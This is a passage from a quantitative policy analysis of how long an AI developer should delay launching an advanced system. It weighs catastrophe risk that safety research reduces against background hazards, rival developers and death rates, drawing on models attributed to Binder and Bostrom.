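The starting risk does not affect the required productivity. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the bounds stayed the same because the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the hazard. A slower takeoff lowers the two bounds slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59 if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. But under the policy that meets the promises, customers then lose 43% of the value of five years of AI services, compared with 13% in the main scenario.

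If safety research achieves nothing, delay can increase the chance of catastrophe. Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30. They lower the chance of catastrophe by 59 percentage points at the fitted productivity of safety research, but raise it by 5.4 points if that research is useless, because the developer passes through the same stages of capability while operating each dangerous model for longer. Under the same assumption, making developers do their research with older models especially slows the last and most dangerous months, and raises the risk by 16.8 points.

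A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when research achieves nothing. The first model is relatively safe to keep running, and by the end of the year the developer has four times as much computing power, so it gets through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that catching up quickly after the pause adds no danger of its own. If it does, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn it might, the benefit could disappear.

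### Slow research makes other disagreements larger

Changing one input at a time doesn't show how strongly the background hazard and the pace of research interact, so the next table varies both. The initial risk stays at 20%, and there is no rival.

| Background hazard a year | Research removes 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 322 years | 95 years | 53 years | 11 years |
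| 0.1% | 79 years | 46 years | 29 years | 7.1 years |
| 1% | None | 4.0 years | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |

If research removes half the risk each year, a 125-fold difference between estimates of the background hazard changes the recommended launch date by seven years. The same difference can change the recommendation from launching today to waiting more than three centuries if research removes 1% of the risk each year.

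Faster safety research shortens the recommended delay only when the background hazard is fairly low. Speeding research up from 1% to 10% a year shortens the delay by 50 years when the hazard is 0.1%, but lengthens it from zero to almost eight years when the hazard is 1%.

### Which input matters most

The inputs can be ranked by how many years their published ranges move the best wait, or by how much a wrong estimate lowers the chance of success. The last column below shows how much the chance of success falls if a developer waits the 29 years of Binder's example but the true value is at one end of the range. It gives the loss for whichever end makes it larger.

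| Input | Range | Best wait | Loss from waiting 29 years regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of research | 2% to 64% a year | 72 to 5.2 years | 2.4 percentage points |
| Initial risk | 0.38% to 75% | None to 42 years | 2.5 points |
| Background hazard | 0.008% to 0.17% a year | 53 to 24 years | 0.7 points |
| Rival with a 50% launch risk | 0 to 10% a year | 29 years to none | 28 points |

Measured in years, the recommended delay varies most with the pace of research, over a span of 67 years, followed by the initial risk, at 42 years. The background hazard and the rival each have a span of 29 years. Treating the natural rates as estimates of the whole background hazard would widen its span to 69 years, the largest of all, but this would assume that human causes add nothing to the hazard.

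The inputs rank differently when errors are measured by their effect on the probability of survival. Getting the background hazard wrong by a factor of about ten lowers that probability by less than one percentage point, because it changes little around the best launch date. Mistakes about research or the initial risk lower it by two or three points. Overlooking a dangerous rival lowers it by 28 points, since the rival will almost certainly launch within the 29 years.

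The rival's place in this ranking is less certain than the others. Its range is only illustrative, because nobody has converted the published leads, which run to months, into a yearly launch rate. The 50% launch risk is also an assumption. But even if the rival's launch risk were only 20%, with the same 10% yearly chance of going first, overlooking it would still lose 4.5 points, more than any other mistake in the table.

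The recommended delay also depends on the choice of aim, which isn't an empirical input. In Binder's example, switching the aim from humanity's survival to the life expectancy of people now alive shortens the delay from 29 years to 8 months. Varying the input for the background hazard or the rival across its range changes the delay by about as much.

### If the rates change during the wait

All these calculations assume that λ and r stay constant throughout the wait, which is a modest assumption over two or three years but a very strong one over seventy. The longest delays in the tables are the least reliable because they depend on very low hazards or very slow research continuing unchanged for most of a century.

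Suppose natural dangers, at 1 in 87,000 a year, are the only threat for the next three decades, and a new technology then raises the hazard to 0.1% a year. The best wait is 30 years, down from 71 if the hazard stayed at the natural rate. Today's hazard is the same in both cases, so measuring it accurately would not reveal that 71 years is too long.

The usual rule, which compares gains and losses one year at a time, can also set the launch too early when the background hazard is temporarily high, because it treats the current hazard as permanent. If the hazard is 1% a year during a ten-year crisis and 0.1% afterwards, the rule sets the launch at 7.9 years, while the crisis is still under way, with an 84.4% chance of success. Waiting until year 29 raises the chance to 87.9%.

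Changes in the pace of research have less predictable effects. Suppose research removes 10% of the risk a year for a decade and then slows to 2%. The best launch date stays at about year 29, but the risk at launch is 4.7% instead of the 0.9% it would have been without the slowdown. If research slows to 1%, the developer should launch as soon as it slows, in year 10, at a risk of 7%. The chance of success is almost the same in both cases, 92.5% and 92.1%, although the launch dates are 19 years apart.

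Bostrom's multiphase tables give the best pause when safety progress starts fast and slows in steps. In the first of his eight schedules, a finished system already exists. Research removes risk at 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when a phase ends. A large change in the initial risk often doesn't change the best pause, but a small one can extend it into the next phase.

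With the same schedule, a 20% initial risk and a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait under the survival aim is 33 years, close to the 29 years in the steady case. But launching after 6.3 years has a 91.3% chance of success, and waiting the remaining 27 years raises it only to 92.2%. Anyone who expects early gains to give way to slow progress therefore has little reason to insist on the full wait, especially if a rival might appear.

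The recommended delay can also depend on the death rate. With an initial risk of 80% on that schedule, the best pause in Bostrom's model is 6.3 years at present death rates. The pause falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles and rises to 18 years if the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years at both the present and the lower death rate. These figures include a 3% discount rate; without it, the pauses at low mortality would be longer.

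The recommended delay can be negative if the decision-maker can also speed up development. Suppose the finished system is five years away and research until then removes 5% of the risk a year. With a 20% initial risk, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to finish the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is 3.7 years earlier than a launch would otherwise have been possible. This result depends entirely on rapid safety progress early in the pause. Rushing would be a serious mistake if the finished system were no easier to make safe than its predecessors.

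If the rates are constant, a developer who repeats the calculation each year gets a delay one year shorter each time, so the launch date doesn't change. But the date moves later if research progresses more slowly than expected. A developer who planned on 10% progress a year and found after a decade that the true rate was 2% would have to move the launch from year 29 to year 72. Bostrom sees a similar danger even if research doesn't disappoint. If the decision-makers are never very old or very sick, each new generation may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch might never happen.
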